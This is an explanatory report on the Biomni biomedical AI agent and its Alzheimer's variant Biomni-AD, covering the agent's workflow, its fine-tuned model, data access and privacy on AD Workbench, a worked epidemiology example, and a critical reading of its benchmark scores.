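The preprint illustrates the process with the question of whether oncogenic pathways are enriched among the genes whose activity differs between groups of cells in a file of single-cell data.

A pathway is a set of genes that contribute to the same function, such as making a cell divide. Oncogenic pathways can help cause cancer when they malfunction. A pathway is enriched in a list of genes if the list contains more of the pathway's genes than expected by chance.

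Biomni's plan has four items. It will group the cells and find the genes that differ, load lists of genes from oncogenic pathways, test for enrichment, and check the results against published papers and databases. The code for the first three might look like this in outline:

```
cells = load the data file
remove poor-quality cells
groups = put similar cells together

for each group:
    changed = genes whose activity differs from the other groups
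    for each oncogenic pathway:
        overlap = genes that are in both "changed" and the pathway
        p = chance of an overlap at least this large by luck
        save the group, pathway, overlap and p

correct every p for the number of tests
list the pathways that still stand out
```

The agent would normally write this code in pieces. In the preprint's diagram, the first piece returns a list of genes that includes DKK1, TIMP1 and SPP1, and the agent then goes back to its checklist.

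Suppose the next piece of code finds no overlap between the changed genes and any pathway. A likely cause is that the two lists use different names for the same genes. The data file might list the gene APOE by its catalogue code, ENSG00000130203, while the pathway lists use "APOE". The code would not produce an error message, because an overlap of zero is a valid result. The agent would have to recognise that zero matches everywhere is suspicious, convert the names and try again.

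The test works by counting. For example, a small experiment might measure 20 genes, 5 of which belong to a certain pathway, and find that 4 of the 20 differ between two groups of cells. If those 4 were selected at random, about 1 would belong to the pathway (4 × 5/20 = 1), but the analysis finds 3.

There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 genes from 20. In 150 of them, exactly three of the genes belong to the pathway, because there are 10 ways to choose three of its five members and 15 ways to choose the remaining gene. In another 5, all four genes belong to the pathway. The chance of getting three or more pathway genes by luck is therefore 155/4,845, or about 3.2%, which is the value of p in the code.

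A probability of 3.2% would pass the 5% threshold that many scientists use if the agent were testing only one pathway, but it is testing many. With 50 pathways of this size, luck alone would produce one or two results this good (50 × 3.2% = 1.6). A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.1%. Three genes out of four then falls far short, and even four out of four would narrowly miss. Real experiments measure thousands of genes, so they can provide much stronger evidence.

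The result also depends on which genes the code treats as the pool. Here the right pool is the 20 genes in the experiment. If the code instead used all of the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins, it would still run without an error, but it would calculate the probability of the same three matches as about 3 in 100 billion.

Even a correct enrichment result doesn't show that the cells are cancerous, because many genes in oncogenic pathways also control normal growth and healing. The agent can find this out before it writes the answer, when it checks the papers and databases in the fourth step of its plan.

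### What checks the work?

The preprint's methods section doesn't describe a separate checking step. According to the preprint, the agent continues until it reaches an "accurate, validated solution", but in the released code the language model determines when to stop.

DeepLearning.AI's *A Research Agent for All Biology* describes a stronger safeguard, in which a second copy of Claude 4 Sonnet checks each intermediate output to judge whether the agent followed a proper procedure or made something up. If the output fails this check, the agent has to repeat the step. The Peking University diagram of the released code shows only two stages, one that generates replies and one that runs code, so the check may be optional or belong to another version of Biomni.

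Such a judge could be useful when the agent reports a number that no code produced. It might be less useful for a mistake like using the wrong pool of genes, because a copy of the same model could easily make the same mistake.

Scientists can check Biomni's work. Its web interface shows the intermediate steps and which tools the agent used, and the open-source version can save the whole record of a run as a PDF. The Stanford researchers used such records to go through the agent's steps and code by hand and find out whether its conclusions came from the data or were hallucinated by the language model. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports in its summary of the *Science* paper that Biomni can produce plausible but wrong outputs and that its makers expect a scientist to verify them.

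Scientists may also have to repeat corrections in a new session, such as a change to Biomni's choice of genes. AACR found that users had reported problems with the agent's memory between sessions, although Leskovec has said that it adapts over time to the way a researcher works.

### Biomni-R0: a model trained for the environment

The general-purpose models Biomni normally uses were not made for this environment, so they have to work out how to use its tools from descriptions. The preprint suggested that practice might help. In September 2025, Ryan Li, Kexin Huang and three colleagues released Biomni-R0, a language model trained by doing tasks in Biomni-E1.

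According to Biomni's model card, its developers started with Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, the model might get a list of five genes from a stretch of DNA associated with a disease and have to say which one is responsible. It could query databases, write code to compare the evidence and give an answer. If attempts that check a certain database tend to succeed, the model will gradually check it more often.

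The most specific public account of the reward is an unsigned blog post, *Biomni-R0* (2025), so it deserves some caution. According to the post, the team rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the right format. They had first trained it to imitate good examples of Claude 4 Sonnet at work, which taught it how to set out its reasoning. They also ran the tools separately from the model so that expensive chips didn't sit idle during database queries.

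A reward for correct answers is easy to calculate, but a model can earn it through a lucky guess as well as through sound reasoning. In the five-gene example, a model that picks at random will earn the reward a fifth of the time.

The developers tested Biomni-R0 on Biomni-Eval1, their own benchmark, which has 433 questions of ten kinds. They include finding the gene responsible for a disease, diagnosing rare conditions and choosing how to deliver CRISPR into cells. The blog post gives these average scores, where 1 is perfect, and *S1-NexusAgent* has the same ones:

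| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before the training | 0.346 |
| Biomni-R0-8B, a smaller version | 0.588 |
| Biomni-R0-32B | 0.669 |

The training nearly doubled the larger model's score. The smaller model has about a quarter as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), yet it easily beat the untrained larger one. According to the blog post, the smaller model also beat Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, which had no special training for Biomni's environment.

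The biggest improvement was in rare disease diagnosis, from 0.03 to 0.67. Some of that may have little to do with medical knowledge, because the preprint's version of this task requires the agent to give the disease's number in a standard catalogue as well as its name, in a set format. A model that doesn't know how to look up the number could score badly even when it has a good idea of the diagnosis.

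The scores are good evidence that practice in an environment makes a model better at using it, but weaker evidence about research in general, because the same group created the environment, the benchmark and the model. Biomni-R0 also quickly lost its lead on the benchmark. By February 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences team had reported a new best result with *S1-NexusAgent*, which also covers chemistry and materials science.

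Biomni-R0 is an optional part of the open-source release. To run the larger version, a lab needs two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The developers recommend using Biomni-R0 for the reasoning and a commercial model such as Claude for the database queries. A hospital that wanted to keep everything on its own computers would have to change this set-up.

Neither the Biomni-R0 model card nor the description by Phylo, the company that grew out of the project, mentions Biomni-AD. There is no good reason to assume that the prize-winning agent uses Biomni-R0, or to credit the agent with that model's scores.

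## What was added for Alzheimer's research, and who can use it?

Biomni-AD differs from Biomni mainly in the data it can use. The team has added a curated collection of Alzheimer's datasets and is connecting the agent to AD Workbench, the AD Data Initiative's free research platform. Researchers anywhere are supposed to be able to use Biomni-AD there for free, but as of December 2026 the initiative doesn't appear to have announced a launch. Anyone can already download Biomni, which lacks the Alzheimer's additions.

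### The Alzheimer's data and tools

According to Mount Sinai, Biomni-AD has a curated Alzheimer's data lake and more than 180 specialised tools. It can combine genetics, single-cell data, CRISPR screens, protein measurements, biomarkers and clinical records in one analysis. A scientist interested in a gene near a known risk variant could ask whether it is active in microglia, whether switching it off in a CRISPR screen had any effect, and whether patients have an unusual amount of the protein it encodes in their blood. The original Biomni has software for this kind of work, but it would first have to find suitable Alzheimer's data.

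Neither Mount Sinai's announcement nor the AD Data Initiative's page for the team names a dataset in the lake or any of the 180 tools. The only paper on the team's reading list is the Biomni preprint, and most of the other links are also about Biomni. The exceptions include Kuan-lin Huang's copy of the code and the website of the ADA Consortium, a collaboration the team is planning. Without a list of datasets, a scientist can't judge how recent the data are, or whether they include enough people of African or Asian ancestry for the results to apply widely.

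The tool counts don't clearly show what was added for Alzheimer's research either. The *Science* paper reports 150 tools for Biomni, which suggests that about 30 were added for Alzheimer's. But Biomni's website listed far fewer tools at the time, so the total depends on the version and on what the developers count as a tool.

The data lake probably can't hold everything a researcher would want, because a team can share a dataset only if it has the right to do so. In genetics, the data it can share is often limited to summary statistics, which give the strength of the link between each DNA variant and the disease across a whole study, without information about individuals. These are enough to find the genes near the strongest links, but they usually can't show whether women with a certain variant fell ill earlier than men with the same one. To answer that, the agent needs individual records,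 most of which are in repositories that require permission.

This is why the connection to AD Workbench matters. Kexin Huang told Dementia Researcher that he wants the agent to pick the right dataset, or combination of datasets, for a scientist's question. In the June 2026 podcast, he said the team was still trying to do this.

He also called collaboration with the scientist a key feature, so Biomni-AD asks questions and needs approval for its plan before it runs anything. If someone asks which genes are more active in Alzheimer's, for example, the agent might ask which part of the brain to look at and whether to compare patients with healthy people or people with another dementia. Correcting a misunderstanding at this stage takes a minute, rather than perhaps a week once somebody has built on the results.

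Related tools have similar features, however. Phylo, the company that grew out of the Biomni project, advertises clarifying questions and joint planning in its product, and Stanford HAI reports that scientists can review Biomni's plans and step in at any time. The approval step is a useful safeguard, but the Alzheimer's data are the better reason to choose Biomni-AD.

### How experts' methods get into the agent

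When the agent does badly at a task, the developers find an expert who does it well and "codify" that person's method, as Kexin Huang put it, so that the agent can imitate it. Every other user then gets the benefit. He did not explain what form the codified knowledge takes. Biomni already has a library of short written guides that the language model can consult, and Biomni-AD may well use the same mechanism. A guide to comparing two groups might look like this invented example:

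```
Comparing Alzheimer's rates between two groups

1. Ask the user: existing cases, or new cases per year?
2. Count the people in each group by five-year age band.
3. Check how each study diagnosed the disease.
4. Compare the groups within each age band, then combine.
5. Report deaths and dropouts next to the new cases.

Stop and ask if any age band has fewer than 20 cases.
```

The program adds a guide like this to the prompt when the task seems relevant, without changing the language model itself. Because the guide is text, experts can read and correct it, which they can't do with the billions of numbers inside a model. The model may not follow every line, though.

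Biomni-AD's guides could also spread one expert's habits. When biologists clean single-cell data, they often discard cells with a lot of mitochondrial RNA, because it can mean that a cell was dying when the lab processed it. In a diseased brain, some of those cells may be sick in the way the scientist wants to study. Laboratories choose different cut-offs, but if a guide contains only one, everyone who uses the agent may adopt it without noticing. It would help if the team published the guides with the names of the experts behind them.

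Leskovec told The Stanford Daily that one of the hardest problems was teaching the agent to reason like a scientist. Codified methods can help it do that on familiar tasks, but they are less useful for questions that no expert has worked out how to answer.

### AD Workbench, and why an agent can't read all of it

Bose said on the podcast that AD Workbench offers about 350 datasets on nearly a dozen linked platforms. Anyone can browse its catalogue, the AD Discovery Portal, without an account. To analyse data, a researcher registers, requests a workspace and applies for each dataset, stating which workspace it should go to. The dataset appears there once the data's owner approves the request.

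A workspace is a private area in the cloud with its own computers. The AD Data Initiative provides up to 5 terabytes of shared storage and a standard machine with four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, similar to an ordinary laptop. Larger machines are available on request. Researchers can write code in R or Python, install other software and bring in their own data. To take results out, they must send them through an "airlock", a checkpoint that enforces the data owners' conditions.

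Access depends on what the participants agreed to. Someone who gave blood for a study in 1998 may have consented to dementia research by universities but not to use by companies. The study's owners have to respect those limits, so permission for an agent to use one dataset doesn't extend to another, even when both are in the same catalogue.

McHugh and colleagues explain that owners can also choose how their data are shared. In the centralised model, the AD Data Initiative stores a copy. In the distributed model, the data stay with the owner, and only selected records go to the workspace. In the federated model, no records move. The researcher sends a query to where the data are stored and gets back the results of the analysis. Toga, Phatak, Pappas and colleagues (2023) describe the coalition's software for this in *The pursuit of approaches to federate data*.

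Federated data would be awkward for an agent like Biomni, because much of its skill comes from looking at a table, noticing a problem and rewriting its code. If a column mixes ages in years with ages in months, the agent can see that at once when it has access to the table. If it gets back only an average age of 214, it has to guess what went wrong, and it may have to wait for the data's owner to release each new result.

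Even with every permission, the size of the data would be an obstacle. One dataset on the platform, from the Global Neurodegeneration Proteomics Consortium, has 250 million protein measurements from 35,000 samples. Language models read text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. Even if each measurement took up just one token, the dataset would fill 250 prompts of a million tokens each. The agent therefore has to write code to read the table, and the model sees only column names, a few example rows and summaries.

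### What happens to participants' data?

The language model often runs on an outside company's servers. The open-source version of Biomni, for instance, uses Anthropic's Claude by default and needs an API key from the user's Anthropic account. The data file stays on the machine where the code runs, but the program sends the code's output to the model.

What the company receives therefore depends on what the code prints. Printing the average age of 500 women sends the company's server one number, but printing the first five rows of the table, as programmers routinely do to check the column names, sends it five people's records. An error message may also include the entry that caused the error.

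McHugh and colleagues require owners to anonymise data before sharing them on AD Workbench, so the five records wouldn't include names. But a genome is nearly unique to one person, and a combination such as age, region and a rare illness can sometimes identify somebody. The airlock might not help, because it was built to control exported results, and data can also leave in a message to a language model.

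The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set rules for using restricted genomic data with AI in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). Researchers with access to the data may not put it into public AI tools, including in prompts. If they train a generative model on the data, they may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they must give it up when the project closes. The National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data* says the data may go only to people and organisations named in the access request.

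The rule could affect Biomni-AD considerably. More than 150 NIH-funded studies joined AD Workbench's catalogue in 2025, according to *Driving Discoveries in ADRD* (AD Data Initiative, 2025). Some of these likely include restricted genetic data. The details of the rule may change, since NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy on restricted data in December 2025.

Institutions that use commercial models can limit the exposure in several ways, including by contract. Dartmouth, the US college, tells its staff that OpenAI's business terms rule out training on customers' data by default. That keeps the data out of future models, but OpenAI's servers still receive them, so such a contract may not satisfy a rule that restricts who can have the data.

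An institution could also run a company's model in a cloud account it controls. The British government does this with a chatbot that answers questions about public services. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, the chatbot uses an Anthropic model on Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic can't see the questions or the material used to answer them. A similar setup looks feasible for Biomni-AD, because AD Workbench runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and the open-source Biomni code accepts models hosted on Azure.

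The most cautious choice is to run an open model inside the workspace itself, but even a fairly small one such as Biomni-R0 needs much more computing power than a standard workspace has.

Neither the coalition nor the team has said publicly which arrangement Biomni-AD will use. In April 2026, Bose promised that AD Workbench's users would soon be able to train and adapt their own models there without any data leaving, but that doesn't settle where the language model behind Biomni-AD will run. Anyone requesting data to use with Biomni-AD should find out where the model will run before applying, and tell the data's owner.

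### A worked example: why do more women than men get Alzheimer's?

Bose's question is useful for seeing what an agent could do and what it would have to leave to a person. The hypothetical session below illustrates how Biomni-AD might handle it, using invented patient numbers.

The agent should first ask whether "get" refers to prevalence, the number of people who have Alzheimer's at a given moment, or incidence, the number of new cases each year. Prevalence also depends on how long people live after falling ill, so incidence is more closely tied to the cause. The agent should also ask whether to identify cases by doctors' diagnoses or by biological evidence, such as a brain scan that shows amyloid. Suppose the scientist wants both prevalence and incidence and chooses doctors' diagnoses because more studies recorded them.

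The agent could search the catalogue and shortlist cohorts, which are groups of people whom researchers follow over time. BIOCARD, the Johns Hopkins study, looks promising for studying new cases because its 470 or so participants were healthy when they joined, but a group that size will produce few diagnoses. The Barcelonaβeta Brain Research Center recently made its ALFA+ cohort available through AD Workbench. ALFA+ follows people before they have symptoms, so it would be better for testing whether the earliest biological changes differ between women and men. Drug trials can't be used to measure the risk of becoming ill if everyone in them was already ill.

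The scientist has to check how each study recruited people. If the organisers deliberately enrolled 200 female and 200 male patients, the data will show no sex difference in the number of cases, even if there is one in the population. An agent may miss this because the explanation is often in a paper about the study's design, not in the table.

**Requesting access.** The agent could draft the applications, but a person has to sign the agreements and be responsible for keeping them. McHugh and colleagues reported that data owners had approved 74% of requests. If the scientist needed ten datasets and each request independently had that chance, all ten would be approved only about 5% of the time. The real odds may be better, since some of the unapproved requests may still have been waiting for an answer. The scientist should decide in advance which datasets are essential. It would also be wise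 to settle the analysis plan during the wait, before anyone can be tempted to adjust it to the results.

Studies sometimes use different labels for the same variable, and AD Workbench offers a map between three common naming systems that the agent could use. Studies may also define a diagnosis differently. One may count a doctor's opinion as Alzheimer's, another may require a positive biomarker test, and a third may use the term for all dementia. The agent can convert the labels, but a dementia expert should decide whether the diagnoses are similar enough to combine.

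A common US method of anonymising health records puts everyone aged 90 or over in one group, to protect the privacy of the few people who live that long. This makes the data on age least precise in the age range that matters most for this question, because dementia is very common at those ages and women outnumber men.

Biomni-AD is also supposed to flag and fix likely data-entry errors. If a study of older adults includes a 17-year-old, the agent might guess that the age should be 71. Deleting the value is safer than guessing, and either way the scientist should see a list of every change.

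**Adjusting for age.** Suppose the combined data contain 1,000 women and 1,000 men:

| Age | Women | Women with Alzheimer's | Men | Men with Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–74 | 400 | 12 (3%) | 600 | 18 (3%) |
| 75–84 | 300 | 39 (13%) | 300 | 36 (12%) |
| 85 and over | 300 | 105 (35%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 156 (15.6%) | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) |

Women and men have similar rates within each age band. The women's overall rate is nearly twice the men's mainly because three times as many women as men are 85 or over. To make a fair comparison, the agent can calculate what each sex's rate would be if both had the same mix of ages. In the whole group, 50% are 65–74, 30% are 75–84 and 20% are older. Applying those shares to both sexes gives a rate of 12.4% for women (0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 13 + 0.2 × 35) and 11.1% for men.

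The gap has shrunk from 7.2 percentage points to 1.3, so age accounts for about four-fifths of it. The rest could be chance, since with this many people the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about 1.5 points higher in men to 4 points higher in women. The data can't show whether there is any difference left to explain, so an agent that went straight on to five biological hypotheses would be going beyond its evidence.

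**Adjusting for survival.** The agent would then turn to new cases. People who die of something else first can't develop Alzheimer's, and men tend to die younger. In a hypothetical group of healthy 75-year-olds, 3% of those still alive and free of the disease develop it each year, regardless of sex, while 4% of the healthy women and 7% of the healthy men die. After 20 years, about 33% of the women but only 26% of the men will have developed Alzheimer's, even though their yearly risk was the same.

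The right number depends on the purpose. A biologist looking for a cause would want the yearly risk among people who are still alive and well, while a government planning care homes would want the share of people who will eventually need one. The software can calculate either, but the scientist has to choose which one to use.

Heart disease kills many men in their sixties and seventies, so those who reach 85 may be unusually healthy, with good blood vessels that also protect the brain. This could make old age look safer for men than it would be if everyone survived. The agent can check whether the surviving men had lower blood pressure, but it can't observe what would have happened to the men who died, so no formula can remove this problem. A statistician should decide which assumptions are reasonable and ask for the analysis under more than one.

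If larger datasets still showed a gap between women and men, the agent could test whether it varied with APOE type, age at menopause or education. Many women born in the 1930s had less schooling than their brothers, so adjusting for education might shrink the gap. But if less schooling is part of the reason women get Alzheimer's more often, the adjustment would hide that cause.

The final report should give the gap before and after each adjustment, with the uncertainty, the code and the number of people excluded. It should also list the datasets that the owners refused to share. After the scientist has checked the report, the workspace's administrator can release it through the airlock. The scientist would then decide which hypothesis, if any, to test in an experiment.

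Specialists are also studying the same question without the agent. In December 2025 the AD Data Initiative announced a consortium on sex and gender differences, led by four professors in the United States and Sweden. It will use existing data to study why so many women develop the disease, and will consider which new data researchers need to collect. Its results could be a good test for Biomni-AD if someone gave the agent the same datasets before the consortium published its conclusions.

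### What researchers can use now

| | Status in December 2026 | Cost | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni-AD | No launch announced | Free, once released | Researchers worldwide, through AD Workbench |
| AD Workbench | Open | Free, including standard computing | Qualified researchers at universities and research organisations |
| Biomni's code | Open | Free, but users pay for any commercial language model | Anyone who can install it |
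| Biomni Lab | Open | Reported as free in July 2026 | Biologists, with a programme for universities |

The coalition's description of AD Workbench in July 2026 listed many tools for writing code and analysing data, but not Biomni-AD. The AD Data Initiative's *AAIC 2026 Knowledge Hub*, its page for that month's big Alzheimer's conference, didn't announce a launch either, and the initiative's home page still didn't mention the agent in October. Some scientists may have early access. Kexin Huang said on the podcast that those who had tried the platform liked it, but didn't say how many had tried it.

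He also suggested why a release might take time. A prototype is relatively easy to build now, he said, but real users soon find problems with it. The agent has to almost never make things up, handle many users at once, work smoothly with AD Workbench and be pleasant to use. If the service is free, someone also has to pay for the language model each time a researcher runs an analysis, and the team hasn't said who will.

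AD Workbench lets people install their own software, so in the meantime a researcher with programming skills may be able to run the open-source version of Biomni in a workspace alongside approved Alzheimer's data. This substitute would not include Biomni-AD's data lake or extra tools, and the researcher would have to make sure that the data agreements allowed the use of an outside language model.

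Biologists who don't want to install anything can use Biomni Lab, the successor to Stanford's original website. Phylo runs it and describes it as a workspace where scientists and agents work together. Ling reported in July 2026 that Biomni was free, but Phylo has venture funding and will presumably want paying customers eventually. If Phylo puts its best improvements into Biomni Lab, someone will have to decide whether Biomni-AD gets them too, and the public plans for Biomni-AD don't cover this.

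Stanford HAI counted 15,000 scientists who had given Biomni 100,000 tasks. That is fewer than seven each on average, so many of them probably tried it a few times and did not make it part of their routine. Biomni-AD will have a smaller audience at first. AD Workbench has more than 10,000 registered users in at least 129 countries, but in April 2025, when it had 6,178, only a little over 500 logged in during an average month. At the same rate, about 800 people a month would be using AD Workbench when Biomni-AD arrives there.

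## How did Biomni score in its developers' tests?

Biomni outscored a language model working alone in every test its developers reported, and it matched human experts in a few. These results are for Biomni, the general-purpose agent, not Biomni-AD. The AD Data Initiative gave no measurements when it announced that Biomni-AD is more accurate than general AI models. Biomni's results offer some support for that claim, but none of the tests focused on Alzheimer's disease, and Biomni's lead is much smaller when the competing system can also run code.

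Most of the detailed numbers come from the 2025 preprint *Biomni*, in which the developers compared Biomni with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released that February. Biomni presumably ran on the same model, since the developers wanted to isolate the effect of its tools and design, but the preprint's main text doesn't name the model Biomni used. *A Research Agent for All Biology* repeats several of the preprint's scores but attributes them to Claude 4 Sonnet. Much stronger models have appeared since. A better model could increase Biomni's lead by making better use of the tools, or reduce it by doing more without them.

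### Exam questions

LAB-Bench is a collection of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. The Stanford team used two kinds. A database question might require finding which of several genes is linked to a disease in one public database but not in another. A sequence question might require working out what protein fragment a given stretch of DNA encodes. The agent could decline to answer if it lacked information.

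The developers used 45 questions to improve Biomni's tools and its connections to databases. They then tested it on 315 others and averaged the results of three runs. Biomni got 74.4% of the database questions right, compared with 74.7% for human experts and 40.8% for a general coding agent. It got 81.9% of the sequence questions right, and the experts got 78.8%.

Biomni's lead over the coding agent is too big to be luck. It is also expected, since Biomni has a ready-made function for querying each large database, while a coding agent has to work out how each one works. The developers could use the practice questions to fix those functions before the real test, and the preprint doesn't mention similar adjustments to the coding agent.

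The comparison with people is less certain. *Biomni* doesn't give the number of questions of each kind in its main text. If they were split evenly, each score has a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points, so Biomni could be somewhat better or worse than the experts at either kind. The total is also in some doubt, because the methods section gives the practice set and the test set as each 12.5% of the benchmark, which can't be right if one has 45 questions and the other 315.

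*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models have come close to a perfect score on some parts of LAB-Bench, or beaten people on them. The database questions were still hard for the models tested, so Biomni's score on those still looks fairly good. But LAB-Bench is multiple choice, which makes it easier than research, where nobody supplies the options. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points on the paper's more realistic sequel to LAB-Bench, in which models mostly have to produce their own answers.

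The developers also tested Biomni on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. They took 52 questions from subjects in biology and medicine, including neuroscience, with at most five from each subject. They had no practice set this time. Biomni got 17.3% right, compared with 6.0% for the language model alone, 12.8% for the coding agent and 12.2% for an agent that could search the literature.

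Those scores amount to 9 correct answers for Biomni and about 3, 7 and 6 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for Biomni's score runs from about 9% to 30%, and the coding agent's score is well within it. The preprint describes Biomni as "significantly outperforming" all three, but its two-question lead over the coding agent could easily be chance.

Biomni got more than four-fifths of the questions wrong, and even its lead over the language model alone is statistically borderline. If Biomni got right the same three questions as the model, plus six more, the two systems disagreed on six questions. If they were equally good, all six would favor the same system about 3% of the time. If Biomni instead won seven disagreements and lost one, a split at least that uneven would happen by luck about 7% of the time.

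### Eight research tasks

Exam questions are a poor imitation of a working day in biology, so the developers also put together eight tasks based on common research jobs:

| Task | What the agent had to do | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Causal genes | Choose the gene behind a trait from those in one stretch of DNA | Accepted answer |
| Causal variants | Choose the DNA variant most likely to affect a trait | Accepted answer |
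| Cell labelling | Name the type of each cell in a single-cell dataset | Original researchers' labels |
| Drug repurposing | Choose five drugs from a list that might treat a disease | Doctors' prescriptions |
| CRISPR screen design | Choose which of 18,939 genes to target in immune cells | Average effect in a published experiment |
| Rare disease diagnosis | Name a disease from symptoms and candidate genes | Experts' diagnosis |
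| Patient's causal gene | Choose the gene behind one patient's illness | Known causal gene |
| Microbiome analysis | Find which microbes go with a disease or other condition | Human experts' analyses |

The preprint's main text reports the results of these tasks only as percentage gains over other systems, with the detailed comparisons in a supplement. It is hard to tell from these gains how good Biomni is at any of the tasks, because a gain of 20% could mean a rise from 5% to 6% or from 75% to 90%. *A Research Agent for All Biology* gives scores for one task, rare disease diagnosis, where Biomni scored roughly 85% and the language model alone scored 5%.

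The *Science* version adds a comparison with senior scientists. According to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), the team tested Biomni on more than 400 research tasks, and it matched the scientists at diagnosing rare diseases, identifying disease-causing genes and repurposing drugs. That result is stronger than any in the preprint, where the team acknowledged that Biomni had "not achieved expert-level performance across all task categories".

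The strength of this evidence depends on the number of questions. The total of more than 400 is close to the 433 in Biomni-Eval1, the benchmark the developers also used for Biomni-R0, but the questions may not be the same. Biomni-Eval1 has ten kinds of question, with an average of about 43 of each. A score of 50% on 43 questions has a margin of error of 15 percentage points, so a scientist and an agent could get similar scores even if one was noticeably better.

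The kind of gene Biomni identified also matters. Finding the faulty gene in a child with a rare disease is different from finding a gene that slightly raises the risk of Alzheimer's. One mutation is often enough to cause a rare disease, whereas in the usual late-onset form of Alzheimer's, many variants each change the risk a little, and most of them don't alter a protein.

### The tasks closest to Alzheimer's research

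**Causal genes.** A genome-wide association study identifies a stretch of DNA, which often contains several genes. APOE, for example, sits next to TOMM40 and APOC1, and people who inherit a certain version of one tend to inherit certain versions of the others. In this test, Biomni got the name of a trait and a list of genes, and had to choose the causal one. The developers took the questions and their wording from an earlier study of whether language models can identify causal genes.

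A language model can answer such a question from memory. Baichoo, Sarkar and Wang (2026) found this in *V2G* when they tested a different agent, which used GPT-5.2, on 135 stretches of DNA. GPT-5.2 chose the accepted gene 79% of the time when given a summary of the evidence the agent had collected, and 86% of the time when given only the trait and a shuffled list of gene names.

The team then paired each gene's name with a different gene's evidence. Accuracy fell to 28%, because the model usually chose whichever name was next to the highest score. This suggests that it relied on memory when it was given only names, and on the ranking when it was given one. The summary contained little more than a score and a few yes-or-no flags for each gene, so fuller evidence might have helped.

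On a question about LDL cholesterol, a gene called TDRD15 ranked first on the evidence, but the model correctly chose APOB, as a biologist would have, based on the fact that APOB encodes the structural protein of LDL particles. This method works best for genes whose role is already well established, but the Alzheimer's researchers who most need help are studying stretches of DNA that nobody has explained.

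Baichoo and colleagues did not test Biomni, which can search databases and papers for much more information than a few flags. But Biomni's score on this task doesn't measure how much of its success came from those searches. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with Biomni-Eval1, which grades the final answer but not the reasoning.

In the causal variant test, the agent had to pick the variant that affects a trait from a list that also contained wrong answers. The correct answers came from Open Targets Genetics, a public resource that links variants to traits and genes. The preprint's main diagram includes the same resource among the databases available to Biomni, and the methods section doesn't mention blocking it during the test.

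If Biomni did look up some answers, that would be good practice in a real laboratory, but its score would be a poor measure of how it handles a newly discovered variant. The test's difficulty also depends on the wrong answers, and the main text doesn't explain how the developers chose them. Variants from distant parts of the genome would be much easier to rule out than close neighbours of the right one.

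**Cell labelling.** The developers used datasets whose cells the original researchers had already labelled, usually with ten or more types. They gave Biomni 20,000 to 50,000 cells from each dataset. A language model judged whether Biomni's labels matched the researchers' labels, and people later checked its decisions. The scoring allowed for different wording and for broader or narrower terms, such as "T cells" and "CD8+ T cells".

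The scoring has to allow for some differences in wording, because laboratories use different names for the same cell. But Alzheimer's researchers often need the narrower term. If "microglia" counted as a match for "disease-associated microglia", an agent could score highly without identifying the cells that made the dataset interesting. The original labels are also one team's judgement, and another team might reasonably have labelled the cells differently.

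Biomni's score on the drug repurposing task depended on how well its choices matched doctors' off-label prescriptions, which are for conditions that regulators haven't approved the drug to treat. Health records contain many such prescriptions, which makes them convenient for scoring, but a prescription doesn't show that the drug works. For example, doctors often give antipsychotics to people with dementia to calm severe agitation. An agent that predicted this would match the records without having found a drug that slows the disease.

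The answer format also made the task harder for a language model without tools. The answer had to consist only of codes from DrugBank, a database of medicines in which the Alzheimer's drug donepezil is DB00843. Biomni can look up these codes, but a model without tools has to recall them. Some of Biomni's advantage on this task may therefore have come from looking up codes.

### What the 402% average means

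*Biomni* reports that the agent beat the language model alone by an average of 402.3% across the eight tasks. The preprint's results diagram shows gains of 1.3%, 8.8%, 9.8%, 54.2%, 162%, 4.8 times and 21 times on seven of the tasks. The gain on the eighth is infinite because the model alone scored zero.

The published average works out exactly if one drops the infinite gain and enters the two multiples as 480% and 2,100%:

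(1.3 + 8.8 + 9.8 + 54.2 + 162 + 480 + 2,100) ÷ 7 = 402.3

A single task therefore accounts for three-quarters of the total. If the language model got 4% on it and Biomni got 84%, for example, Biomni's score would be 21 times the model's. If the model had got 8% instead, the multiple would have been 10.5, and the average gain would have fallen by more than a third, from 402% to 252%.

There also seems to be a small arithmetic error. A score 21 times as high is a gain of 2,000%, not 2,100%, just as doubling a score is a gain of 100%. Correcting both multiples gives an average of about 374%.

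A language model with no tools, no databases and no ability to run code scored almost nothing on some of the eight tasks. It couldn't open a file of microbiome data, for example. But it came close to Biomni on three other tasks, where Biomni's score was less than 10% higher.

The developers also compared Biomni with a coding agent that could call functions and run code, and with the simpler version of Biomni without code-based planning. The medians below are calculated from the individual gains. A median is the middle value, so one extreme result can't distort it.

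| Biomni compared with | Reported average gain | Median gain | Smallest and largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 402.3% | 108% | 1.3%, infinite |
| Coding agent | 43.0% | 19.4% | 3.6%, 180% |
| Simpler version of Biomni | 20.4% | 8.0% | 0.2%, 93.6% |

The coding agent is the most useful comparison, because scientists who don't use Biomni can easily get a general AI system that runs code. Biomni beat it on all eight tasks. If the coding agent scored 50% on a task, the median gain would take Biomni to about 60%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but much smaller than a reader would expect from the 402% figure alone.

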